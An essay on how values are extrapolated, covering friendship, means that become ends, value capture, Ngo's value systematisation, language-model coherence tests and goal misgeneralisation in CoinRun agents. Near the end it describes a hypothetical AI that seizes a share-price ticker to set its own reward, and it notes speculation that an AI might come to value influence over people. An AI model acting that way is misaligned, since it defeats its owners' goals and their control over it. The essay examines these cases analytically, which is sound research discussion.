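The blocked nose is a good comparison only if one could add love to a mind, or remove it, without changing the rest. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that human values are not like that. He wants to know how people could build a very capable artificial mind and still determine its ultimate effects, which would be simpler if a mind's values were all in one place. He calls a value "diasystemic" if it cuts across the mind and consists of many of its other parts, rather than being one more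 separate part.

Benson-Tilsen's main example is friendship. Suppose Ruth and Anna have been friends for forty years. Ruth notices Anna in a crowded street sooner than she would notice an acquaintance. If they have drifted apart, noticing her can restart the friendship. Some of Ruth's skills also depend on Anna, because Ruth developed them in things they did together. When Ruth sits down to play piano duets without Anna, she misses the other pair of hands. Each of these habits supports the rest, and he thinks that together they make up her valuing of Anna.

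Benson-Tilsen then asks what would be left if someone deleted all the "mere models" connected with the friend. Ruth might feel a moment of warmth on seeing Anna, though it isn't clear how she would recognise Anna. The warmth would probably fade, because nothing would draw her back into their old ways of being together. He allows that a whole friendship could conceivably grow again from one emotional event, but says people don't work that way except when they fall headlong in love.

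This is a serious problem for an extrapolation that sorts a person's mind into ends and everything else. "Ruth cares about Anna" would go on the list of ends. Ruth's feel for Anna's jokes and her habit of saving up gossip to tell Anna would look like beliefs and routines, which the procedure could replace with better ones. If Benson-Tilsen is right, replacing them would discard most of the friendship, even though "Ruth cares about Anna" would still be on the list.

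He makes a similar point about liking blueberries. To like them, a person has to know what they are, and she learns that partly by picking them up, so her having the value depends partly on her hands, or on something that does the same job. But not every detail matters equally. Benson-Tilsen himself says that someone with different hands could learn to like blueberries just as well, so a value can survive the replacement of many of its parts. Ruth's friendship could certainly survive her forgetting one holiday. The argument shows that refinement cannot remove all of the supporting parts, but not how many it can change.

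It also does not count against learning general truths about one's values. Benson-Tilsen observes that Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism in general, did not abolish Faraday's earlier experiments. Ruth might similarly learn that she values frankness in all her friends and still love Anna's own way of being frank. Benson-Tilsen says abstraction is a gain, and on the inclusive reading Theo's ascent to Beauty is one such gain. But people sometimes use a general principle in place of the cases it came from. If Ruth started choosing her company by how frank people are, Anna would have to compete with others for her time.

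*Ah Motiva 2* also describes a corrigible AI, meaning one that helps its makers correct it, which would hold its goals much more loosely. It would treat them as stand-ins for some further goal that it doesn't yet know. Keeping a proxy as evidence in this way is sensible for a machine whose makers may have made errors. Ruth couldn't take the same attitude towards Anna for long, because if she thought of the friendship as an experiment on the way to something else, she would no longer care about Anna for Anna's own sake.

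Benson-Tilsen concedes a point that weakens the case against extracting a value from the mind that holds it. Someone could write down that Anna is a good friend and keep the message safe in what he calls a "trusted crypt". If Ruth trusted the message, it might state the value by itself. Friendship would then be spread through the mind only temporarily, and a tidier mind might store it in a sentence.

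Memory loss is a good test of this. Suppose an illness destroys everything Anna remembers about Ruth, but Anna finds "Ruth is my dearest friend" in her own handwriting in her diary and believes it. She invites Ruth to tea, is kind to her, and asks what they used to do together. Without the diary, she would have had no reason to choose Ruth over any other visitor. But at first she is being loyal to a stranger. She doesn't get Ruth's jokes and can't tell when Ruth is upset. If they become close again, it will be because Anna gets to know Ruth anew, with the diary as a starting point. So the diary entry can state the value and help restore it, but the friendship still has to exist in something like the form Benson-Tilsen describes.

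Ruth remembers everything, so her side of the friendship is intact. Whiting and Delaney can explain why she should keep visiting, since she and Anna had forty years together whether or not Anna remembers them. They can even say that Anna has the same reason to care about Ruth, although she can no longer feel its force. Velleman's answer may fail if the illness gets worse, because he thinks dignity depends on a person's capacity to act on reasons. Kieran Setiya thinks the beloved's humanity justifies love instead, so he could still say that Anna is someone to love.

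Suppose a clinic offers Ruth a perfect copy of Anna as she was before the illness, with her wit and all her memories. Bovens mentions such replicas from science fiction and says they wouldn't do, because a replica is not the person you loved. Ruth's habits of attention would respond to the copy at once, and the duets would go better. If she still goes to sit with Anna, she is choosing Anna over better qualities and better company. An extrapolation that had refined her love into a liking for people of a certain kind would send her to the copy. To send her to Anna, it would have to keep her attachment to one particular woman as an end. Some people in Ruth's place might prefer the copy, and nothing in the story shows that they would be confused.

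## Money, virtue and chess as means that become ends

Ruth probably didn't befriend Anna as a means to anything else, but many attachments do begin as means. A widow saves money in case the roof leaks, or a boy practises the piano because his mother insists, and years later they care about the savings and the piano for their own sake. These proxies form within a lifetime, and people can often remember what they first wanted them for. A rule that discarded any attachment going beyond its original purpose, such as caring about savings more than protecting the roof requires, would also remove some of the best things people come to care about, even though it might seem to make extrapolation easy.

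### Mill on virtue and money

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argues that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He also holds that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he has to explain why people desire virtue and money as well. He answers that these things can become parts of happiness. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since its only worth is in what it buys. But people associate it so strongly with everything else they want that they come to love it for itself, and their wish to own it can grow while their wish to spend it fades. People likewise first value virtue because it brings pleasure and, above all, protects them from pain. Later they take pleasure in being virtuous and feel pain when they fall short.

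Mill thinks life would be poor if people couldn't learn to enjoy things they were once indifferent to, because these acquired pleasures last longer and fill more of a life than the primitive ones. He wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as possible, but approves of the love of money only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness. He argues that people who love money, power or fame often become a danger to those around them, while nothing makes a person as much of a blessing to others as loving virtue for itself.

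This test is principled because Mill applies one standard to both loves and ignores their shared origin. It also explains why he wants people to keep virtue as an end. Suppose one shopkeeper is honest because it brings customers back, and another because she loves honesty. Only the second will give the right change to a tourist who will never return. Mill accepts that a virtuous act may sometimes fail to produce the benefits that made it count as virtuous, but he still thinks people should love virtue for its own sake. The love of honesty has become part of the second shopkeeper's happiness, and it serves the general happiness best if she doesn't treat honesty as a means.

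But Mill judges these loves by a different standard from the one by which people acquired them. A miser began saving for his own comfort, whereas Mill asks how the hoarding affects everyone. A miser who troubles nobody and enjoys counting his coins as much as he would have enjoyed good dinners passes Mill's test easily, although he never gets the comfort he was saving for. A woman whose honesty ruins her may pass too, if enough other people benefit. So the test is a good way to decide which acquired ends a society should encourage, but not to work out which ends a person would still endorse if she knew more. The miser and the honest woman could each ask why everybody's happiness should determine which ends they endorse.

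In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objects that Mill contradicts himself by claiming that people desire only pleasure while admitting that they desire money for itself. Mill's best defence is his remark that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because the consciousness of it is a pleasure, or the lack of it a pain. Yet this seems to turn virtue back into a means. Imagine a pill that gives a shopkeeper the pleasure of feeling honest while she cheats her customers. If she wants only that pleasure, she should take the pill. If she refuses, she wants something besides pleasure, and honesty is an end for her in a stronger sense than Mill's theory allows.

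Mill also admits that a settled purpose can outlast the pleasure that first led to it. People may keep doing something out of habit when they no longer desire it, or desire it only because they are used to willing it. He denies that habit makes a purpose good, and values a habitual will to do right only because we need to be able to rely on one another and on ourselves.

### Motives that outlive their reasons

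The psychologist Gordon Allport thought most adult motives worked this way. Sigmund Freud and William McDougall had traced the variety of human interests to a few instincts. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them for their force, so the remaining bond is "historical, not functional".

In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when high standards cost him money. A mother may at first look after an unwanted child because she fears what the neighbours will say. Years later the child is a criminal and the neighbours blame her for indulging him, but she sticks by him.

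These stories show that the first motive has gone, but another may have replaced it. The banker may miss his shipmates or his youth. Allport also cites experiments, mostly on much simpler habits. Rats that learned a task when hungry often performed it when full. Others kept taking a long path to their goal for a time after learning a shorter one. An experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and a month after the experiment began the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, although the ears had healed. This is fair evidence that a habit can outlast its cause for weeks, but a lifelong love of the sea is much harder to explain.

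McDougall had already objected that if a practised means becomes a motive, the skills we practise most should drive us hardest, yet hardly anyone gets dressed for the sake of getting dressed. Allport answers that a skill drives us only while it is imperfect. A small child who is learning to dress does it for its own sake, then loses interest once it is automatic. Art, science and love are never finished, so they can hold someone's interest for life. This is a good answer, but a miser's hoard is never finished either, so incompleteness may keep a motive alive whether or not the motive is worth having.

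Allport also counts phobias as autonomous motives. He cites W. E. Leonard, who traced his intense fear to a fright from a locomotive in early life. Leonard could then explain why he had been afraid as a child but not why he was still afraid, and the fear stayed. His case shows that learning where a proxy came from does not always dissolve it, and that a motive's independence of its origin is no reason to keep it. Leonard's fear was as independent as the banker's love of the sea, but he wanted to be rid of it. His fear had hardened, in that it persisted without serving its first purpose or anything else he cared about. Some misers' love of money has hardened in the same way.

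### The child who plays for sweets

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who wants sweets but has no particular wish to learn the game. He offers the child sweets for playing once a week and more for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as the child cares only about the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time find reasons to play in the game itself, such as the analytical skill and strategic imagination it calls for, and that if he cheats then, he will be defeating only himself.

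MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good, because the child could get them in many other ways. The goods internal to chess are available only to people who play chess or a game very like it, and only those players can properly judge these goods.

Suppose the child, Leo, has come to love chess by the age of twelve. If the sweets stopped, he would keep playing and lose only the sweets. He no longer plays for them, though he may like them as much as ever. A procedure that refined every means towards the end it first served would require him to give up chess as soon as he had enough pocket money to buy his own sweets, since it would treat sweets as the target of chess merely because they came first.

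Leo's case is common. Allport describes a student who chooses a subject because it is compulsory, or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and ends up absorbed in it for life. Neither Leo nor the student planned this. MacIntyre wanted Leo to come to love chess, but at seven Leo would have been baffled to hear that he would one day play without a reward.

### Learning to love music

Agnes Callard calls it aspiration when people take on this kind of change as their own project. Her main example is a student in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Jane. Jane's classmate Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that left her indifferent to music. She doesn't love music yet. She promises herself chocolates for listening a little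 longer, and she can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class.

According to Callard, Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, a single reason with two faces. One face appeals to the person she is now, who likes chocolate and good grades. The other is the value of music, which she will see fully only once she becomes the person she is trying to be. Leo at seven played for sweets and saw no other reason to play, whereas Jane knows that the chocolates are there to help her while she learns to value music.

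In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to explain why she thinks ordinary reasons are not enough. If Jane's love of music follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she valued all along. If it doesn't, it seems to be something that happens to her, not something she does. Callard's answer is that the later self sets the standard. Jane looks up to the music lover she may become, and her present efforts succeed or fail by that later self's standards.

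Callard also denies that Jane could acquire the value by checking her existing values for consistency. A feminist may work out that her feminism commits her to a kind of activism that doesn't interest her. She has then learned that she ought to care about it, but she still doesn't.

Many philosophers hold that a person has reason to do whatever she could arrive at by reasoning well from her present desires. Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that no such reasoning leads to a value the person has yet to learn. If she is right, an extrapolation that only tidied up what Jane wants today would include the chocolates and the grade but leave out the value of music. To include that value, it would have to put some version of Jane through the learning, as Railton's account might by giving her adviser vivid knowledge of what a music lover hears. CEV's condition that people "had grown up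 farther together" also seems to allow for such learning.

Jane's provisional reason was not an error, because she believes nothing false about the chocolates. Fred asked for box A because he was wrong about where the diamond was, whereas Jane correctly thinks the chocolates will keep her in her seat. She treated them only as a means from the start and can drop them when she no longer needs them. If she is mistaken, it is about the music, which may offer her less than she hopes.

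She can find out before the end. Callard, in a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, says that people who know both the subject and the learner can reasonably tell her halfway either to try harder or to give up. A provisional reason is therefore open to correction, though most of those experts will be people who stayed with music, and they may be too ready to recommend it. A recruit to a cult also has kind, experienced people telling him that he will understand later. Hartman, reviewing *Aspiration* for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, reports that for Callard nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because aspiration is tied to good values. On that view the recruit isn't aspiring if what the cult offers is worthless, but as a recruit he can't tell whether it is.

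### Whether Jane needs a special kind of reason

Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain such cases. He used to hate running but liked what came with it, such as being outdoors and having a clear mind. He set out to enjoy the running itself, and he succeeded. Running became easier, and he discovered new pleasures in it, including the sense of mastering his fatigue. At every stage he had enough ordinary reasons to run, though their balance gradually changed.

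Callard could reply that Katsafanas's case is different. She uses the term "self-cultivation" for acquiring a preference whose value one already appreciates, as when someone joins a gym for her health and hopes to develop a taste for exercise. Katsafanas knew what he liked about running before he loved it, whereas Jane can't yet say what there is to like about symphonies.

Katsafanas also replies that people rarely understand their goals completely. A man arguing with a friend about who is to blame may not notice that he is jealous, but he still knows what he is doing. Jane can at least say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, adds that Callard's student never seems to want to listen to music. He compares a real learner to Diotima's Love, who is neither wise nor ignorant and desires what he has only partly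 grasped. If Jane already takes a little pleasure in music, that pleasure can motivate her to keep learning.

This is a weaker refutation than it appears, because on Hartman's reading a partial grasp is exactly what gets Callard out of Strawson's dilemma. Jane's love of music can grow from something she has without being contained in it. It is still disputed whether a small liking can justify a large effort. Hartman describes a student whose present desires would be much better satisfied by a psychology course, so by standard decision theory, she should take it. Callard concludes that the theory leaves out something about learning. But one could also keep the theory and give some weight to what the person's future selves will value, as Richard Pettigrew does in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021).

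The critics are probably right that Jane doesn't need a special kind of reason, but Callard's example still shows a risk in designing an extrapolation. If Jane likes music slightly today, a procedure that weighs her liking only by its present strength will let almost anything outweigh it. The procedure would do better to treat her liking as evidence of what she might come to love.

### Step counts and rankings

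At fifteen, Leo joins a chess website that gives every player a rating, and within a year he plays only for the rating. He used to enjoy strange openings and play on Sundays with his grandfather, a weak player. Both now seem a waste of time to him, because the openings lose him points and the games with his grandfather don't count towards his rating.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes this kind of change. A person has rich and subtle values, or values she is still working out. She finds a simpler version, often a number, in her surroundings and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to herself. Two friends of one of Nguyen's relatives, who wore Fitbits to count their steps, spoiled a European holiday this way. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. Nguyen guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

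He also draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* ranked the schools, some specialised in research and others in social activism, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Many schools gave up their distinctive missions, because schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. The administrators may have been yielding to pressure without changing their values, so Nguyen uses the applicants as his clear example of capture.

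Using a number as a target is harmless if the person stays in control of it. Someone who wants to feel less clumsy after years at a laptop can aim at a daily step count, ask herself after a few months whether her body feels better, and drop the target if it doesn't. Jane uses her chocolates in the same way. A captured person no longer checks whether the target serves her purpose, and she may not notice, because capture can leave her professed values unchanged. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge every paper she writes by its citations. An extrapolation that started from her stated values would include truth but miss that she judges her work by citations.

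Nguyen argues that such numbers fit people badly because institutions need them to mean the same thing to strangers. The English once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide was small in a fertile valley and large in a desert, so only people who knew the area could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but it doesn't measure how many people the land will feed. Step counts and ratings likewise leave out whatever only the person herself could judge.

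The same simplicity makes scores attractive. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe what they find easy to take in, and numbers are very easy. A score also brings the pleasure of a game into ordinary life, because Leo always knows what to aim for and how well he is doing. Other players use the same scale, so he never has to explain himself to them, whereas he would have struggled to tell them what he saw in those strange openings.

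Captured values therefore feel clear, and they are more coherent than the values they replace. At fourteen Leo was torn between winning, beauty and his grandfather, but at fifteen he has no such conflict because two of the three no longer matter to him. Nguyen points out that a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic, with simplified rather than divided values. If successful refinement meant ending up with fewer conflicts and a simpler principle, Leo's would be a model case. The same doubt about using simplicity to judge success applies to value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler ones.

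Many people who buy step counters want the number to become their goal, because they don't trust themselves to exercise without it. Nguyen accepts this, and doesn't think capture is always wrong. A shared, precise target may be worth its drawbacks when the aim is to cut carbon emissions or vaccinate a population. He objects that people lose the chance to adjust their values to their own lives. When he began rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home happy. But this argument depends on how life goes under each value, so it gives Leo little reason to stop pursuing his rating if he thrives on it.

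### Asking Leo

A new end can be absorbed, hardened or captured, or it can remain after the person outgrows the original reason for it. In each case, someone now wants for its own sake what she once wanted as a means to something else, or wants a number that was only meant to measure what she wanted. Returning to the original aim would help in some cases and do harm in others. The miser might benefit from remembering the comfort he was saving for, and the couple with the Fitbits from remembering why they wanted to be fit. Leo at twelve would gain nothing by remembering the sweets, and the shopkeeper would become less reliable if she went back to being honest for the sake of trade.

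Hardened ends are often easy to find because they clash with the rest of a person's life. Leonard hated his fear, and Allport mentions a businessman who works himself into ill health long after he is financially secure. A procedure that searched for inner conflict would detect both cases but miss Leo's attachment to his rating. It might even complete the capture, because any pang he still felt on Sundays would be the only preference that conflicted with the others, and so the obvious one to remove.

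Leo's own judgement may not help much. Mill says elsewhere in *Utilitarianism* that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. At twelve, Leo could compare chess with sweets. By fifteen he has known sweets, chess for its own sake and the rating, and he prefers the rating. Nguyen could reply that Leo no longer pays attention to the other two. We could test this by hiding the rating for a few months, letting him play whom and how he likes, and then asking him again. If he still wanted the rating back, it would be much harder to say that it had captured him.

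## Systematising values in people and in trained models

The rating simplified Leo's values even though he never asked what winning, beauty and his grandfather had in common. People also simplify their values on purpose, by looking for a principle that covers many of their judgements. This is value systematisation, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes in *Value systematization* (2023).

Ngo models the systematisation of values on the way scientists systematise beliefs. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory let biologists explain most animal behaviour through traits that increase genetic fitness. A good scientific theory has to be simple and match the data, and according to Ngo, a good systematisation of values has to be simple and preserve the agent's existing values and goals. He calls this second requirement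 conservatism, in a non-political sense.

Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example of systematising values. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. This gives them clear answers where their old rules conflicted, but they also have to accept many conclusions that most people reject. Ngo therefore thinks utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Milder cases include someone who extends her concern for the people around her to a much wider circle, or who turns many separate worries about damage to nature into environmentalism.

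Suppose a woman values honesty for its own sake and then becomes a utilitarian. She may conclude that honesty matters only as a means to welfare, and start lying whenever it helps. But she need not have first valued honesty as a stand-in for welfare. Perhaps her parents simply taught her not to lie. If so, honesty became a proxy for welfare only when she became a utilitarian. Ines's love of her shelves was a proxy from the start, because she first loved them as a sign that there would be supper. It is harder to say that the utilitarian's old love of honesty was a mistake.

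The comparison with science is also weakest here, because astronomers can observe a planet when two theories disagree about its path, but no comparable observation is available when utilitarianism conflicts with a promise. *Value Generalisation 2*, a post about how AIs might extend human values to new situations, concludes from this difference that some concept must keep playing the role of "human" in an AI's values even when it no longer helps with prediction. An AI whose only goal was to predict the world could drop the concept "human" if it did better by modelling atoms, but we would not want it to drop humans from its values for that reason.

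Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls concretisation. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its makers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn it just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. People likewise start out wanting friendship in general and come to care mainly about particular friends. Concretisation can also combine with systematisation. An agent that has merged all its values except one into a single principle may drop the remaining value because it is disproportionately complicated, even if it is something like boredom, whose loss Yudkowsky thought could ruin the future.

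### The price of an overturned judgement

An invented model makes the trade-off between simplicity and conservatism exact. Hanna has ten moral rules and is considering whether to replace them. She could adopt three principles that together overturn two of her old judgements, or a single principle that overturns five. She scores each option by adding the number of principles to λ times the number of old judgements it overturns, and chooses the option with the lowest score. Here λ is the number of extra principles she would accept to save one old judgement.

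| Option | Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rules, none overturned | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three principles, two overturned | 3 + 2λ | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| One principle, five overturned | 1 + 5λ | 3.5 | 6 | 21 |

The single principle wins if λ is below 2/3, the three principles win if λ is between 2/3 and 3.5, and the ten rules win if λ is above 3.5. Suppose that only the single principle overturns Hanna's judgement that she should keep a promise to her dead aunt. She will then discard that judgement at λ = 0.5 and keep it at λ = 1, so the outcome depends on the choice of λ rather than on anything she has learned about promises.

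Simplicity alone can't settle that choice. If only simplicity mattered, λ would be zero and Hanna would do best with no principles at all. As Thane Ruthenis points out in the discussion under Ngo's post, the simplest values are no values. But Hanna could never revise anything if only conservatism mattered. Ngo says in the same discussion that neither fully systematising values nor fully conserving them is desirable, and that finding the right balance would take a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

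The score also depends on how Hanna counts. She could join her ten rules with "and" and call the result one principle. Ngo suggests measuring a value's simplicity by the concepts the agent already uses to understand the world. This might rule out such tricks, but it makes the answer depend on what Hanna already believes. She also probably shouldn't count every overturned judgement equally. Ngo mentions Westerners who base their morality on preventing harm, which makes them slower than others to condemn eating a dead person who had consented. Hanna might give up her disgust at that much more readily than her objection to torture.

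### What happens to the old values

Ruthenis doubts that anyone should replace old values with a broader one. Suppose someone loves Alice and Bob and starts to plan on the scale of whole countries. She would find it useful to aim for a healthy economy, since that is good for both of them and easier to think about than their separate fortunes. But she would still want the economy to do well for the sake of Alice and Bob, and she should check now and then that it was helping them. On this view, the broad value is a proxy for the narrow ones, which remain her ends. Ruthenis thinks people slide into caring about the broad value for itself because they lose track of the fact that it was a proxy.

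Ngo replies that a broader understanding often changes the narrower ideas it explains. Before Darwin, people noticed that organisms seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but the idea was muddled and mixed with theology. Moral rules can be just as unclear. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to save them. They also think that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. They may be able to reconcile these judgements by finding a further distinction, but looking for one is already a way of systematising.

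Ngo and Ruthenis then argue about a machine. Someone wants a particular gear in it to keep turning, and Ruthenis sees no reason for him to change his mind when he learns what the rest of the machine does. Ngo imagines that the gear repairs itself, losing atoms and gaining new ones until nobody can say whether it is still the same gear. It would then be simpler to value whichever gear moves the piston. Ruthenis answers that anyone who accepts this has discovered what he valued all along. That may be true, but Ruth could hear the same argument about the clinic's copy of Anna and still want the original Anna.

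Ruthenis seems right that a new value's breadth is no reason to demote a clear old one. Ngo's argument is much stronger in cases the old values don't settle. An extrapolation could use Hanna's new principles to decide cases her ten rules leave open, but require a separate argument before using those principles to overturn a judgement she was sure of.

Other readers doubt that people who say they have systematised their values have done so. One of them, Jan, thinks that in many self-described hardcore utilitarians, a somewhat confused verbal part fights with the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another compares a simple written principle to a map of someone's values. If she follows the map where it is wrong, she still has her real values and will probably feel bad. An extrapolation that treated her principle as accurate would then discard values she still has. These are impressions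 of other people rather than evidence about them, and feeling bad is an uncertain sign that someone has acted against her real values, since a man brought up to think dancing is sinful may feel guilty for dancing at a wedding without valuing a life free of dancing.

Wei Dai asks why people simplify their values and offers several guesses. They may want to reason explicitly about what to do, which requires values short enough to put into words. Moral philosophers may gain status from theories that are simple and fit many intuitions. In everyday life, people may be competing to show that they hold the locally approved values, which is easier if those values are simple. Or they may be applying to values a preference for simplicity that works very well for beliefs but may make no sense for values. Only the wish to reason explicitly looks like a good reason to simplify, and Hanna could satisfy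 it by using a summary of her values as a tool, without replacing the values themselves.

### Testing language models for coherence

Ngo is mainly concerned with AIs. He expects advanced systems to start with values close to whatever earned reward in training, many of which people would approve of, and then perhaps to systematise them. An AI that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. One that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting, so it would itself be extrapolating human values. Training tends to favour simple solutions, which encourages systematisation, but it also changes a network gradually, which encourages conservatism. He grants that all this is very speculative. Ruthenis adds that the best examples of systematising come from people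 doing moral philosophy, which is not much like training a network.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, swapping the order to allow for any bias towards the first. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. Larger models produced fewer cycles, and in the largest the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1%. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

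Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, object that it is fairly easy to fit a consistent ranking to a fixed set of answers. They wanted to know whether a preference carries over to a slightly different case. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A is improved. As an invented example, suppose A is a town making its river clean enough for boats. A model that prefers A to B should not switch to B if the river would instead be clean enough to drink.

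They took outcomes from the earlier study and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which made a ladder of seven steps. People reviewed the ladders, another model checked that the steps were in the right order, and 100 ladders survived. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, showing how often it chose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. A curve passed if it never fell. For three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering, the shares that passed were:

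| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one in both columns. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, at least within this family. The test is harsh because a single small dip fails the whole curve, but it is also lenient because a model that chose the same option at every step would pass. Ajavi and colleagues use further measures of trend to allow for this. A model also wrote and checked the ladders, so some apparent failures may be reasonable disagreements about which step is better.

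Values can be coherent without being systematised. Hanna's ten rules might never contradict one another, and a model with a long list of unrelated tastes could pass both tests. To find out whether Ngo is right, researchers would have to follow one model through training and see whether a few broad values came to predict its choices while the old exceptions disappeared.

### The agent that ran past the coin

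A model can consistently pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. The standard example, now an old one, is a small network that plays the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the network only for reaching the coin, but in training they always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

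In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward favoured neither. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it correlates with the intended goal in training and is easier to learn. In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was valuable. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, much as a miser keeps saving long after he has enough.

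More varied training largely fixes the CoinRun agent's mistake. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved goal generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could cope with coins anywhere. But this only works if the designers know in advance which two things that occur together in training will later occur separately.

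Few people would want to preserve the agent's preference for going right. The agent is a tool, and its designers can say what they wanted it to do. Even so, the intended goal is sometimes unclear. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers meant "line" or "yellow", and the training was consistent with both.

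### Keeping several goals open

Stuart Armstrong and his collaborators think an AI should notice when its training leaves the goal open in this way. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, explains the general problem with the concept of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because everything else about dying reliably went with it. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. When features that used to occur together no longer do, the AI has to extend the old concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, a process the primer calls concept extrapolation. This requires the AI to be conservative, but it leaves open which parts of the meaning matter most.

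Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried the idea on the game. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared what it saw there with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent then pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one picture typical of each goal and said which was correct. The researchers tested their agents on 50,000 new levels:

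| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, ignoring the coin | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, averaging both goals | 65.42% |
| Told which goal is correct | 71.70% |

The prudent agent resembles the eater who gave equal weight to sweetness and calories and chose the fruit. Averaging protected it from pursuing only the wrong goal, but it got fewer coins than the agent that knew the correct goal and had used the person's answer to discard the goal of going right. Keeping both goals therefore postponed the decision until somebody who knew the target could make it. When no such person exists, as may be true of Hanna's promise, the averaging would have to continue indefinitely.

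The method is less proven than the word "solving" in the paper's title suggests. The algorithm is proprietary, several of the paper's authors worked for the company that developed it, and even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, a later study by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved results, but when the method used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. The agent seemed not to represent the coin at all. If so, its preference for going right could not be evidence of a half-formed interest in coins, and an extrapolation based only on an agent that had already learned the proxy would have no such interest to refine.

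### An AI that controls its own reward

Extrapolation can also go wrong when the designers have written the reward down exactly. For example, an AI that runs a company might be given the number on the share-price ticker as its reward. While the AI is weak, it can raise the number only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker and sets the number itself. AI researchers call this wireheading.

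In the debate about concept extrapolation, this example supports the awkward claim that wireheading is a perfectly "correct" extrapolation of the AI's reward. The AI's goal was always the number, and the only change is that it can now separate the number from the company. If the number is the target, then the company's health was a proxy, and the AI was right to discard it. The owners would say that the number was a proxy for the company's health. Both descriptions fit everything the AI did while it was weak.

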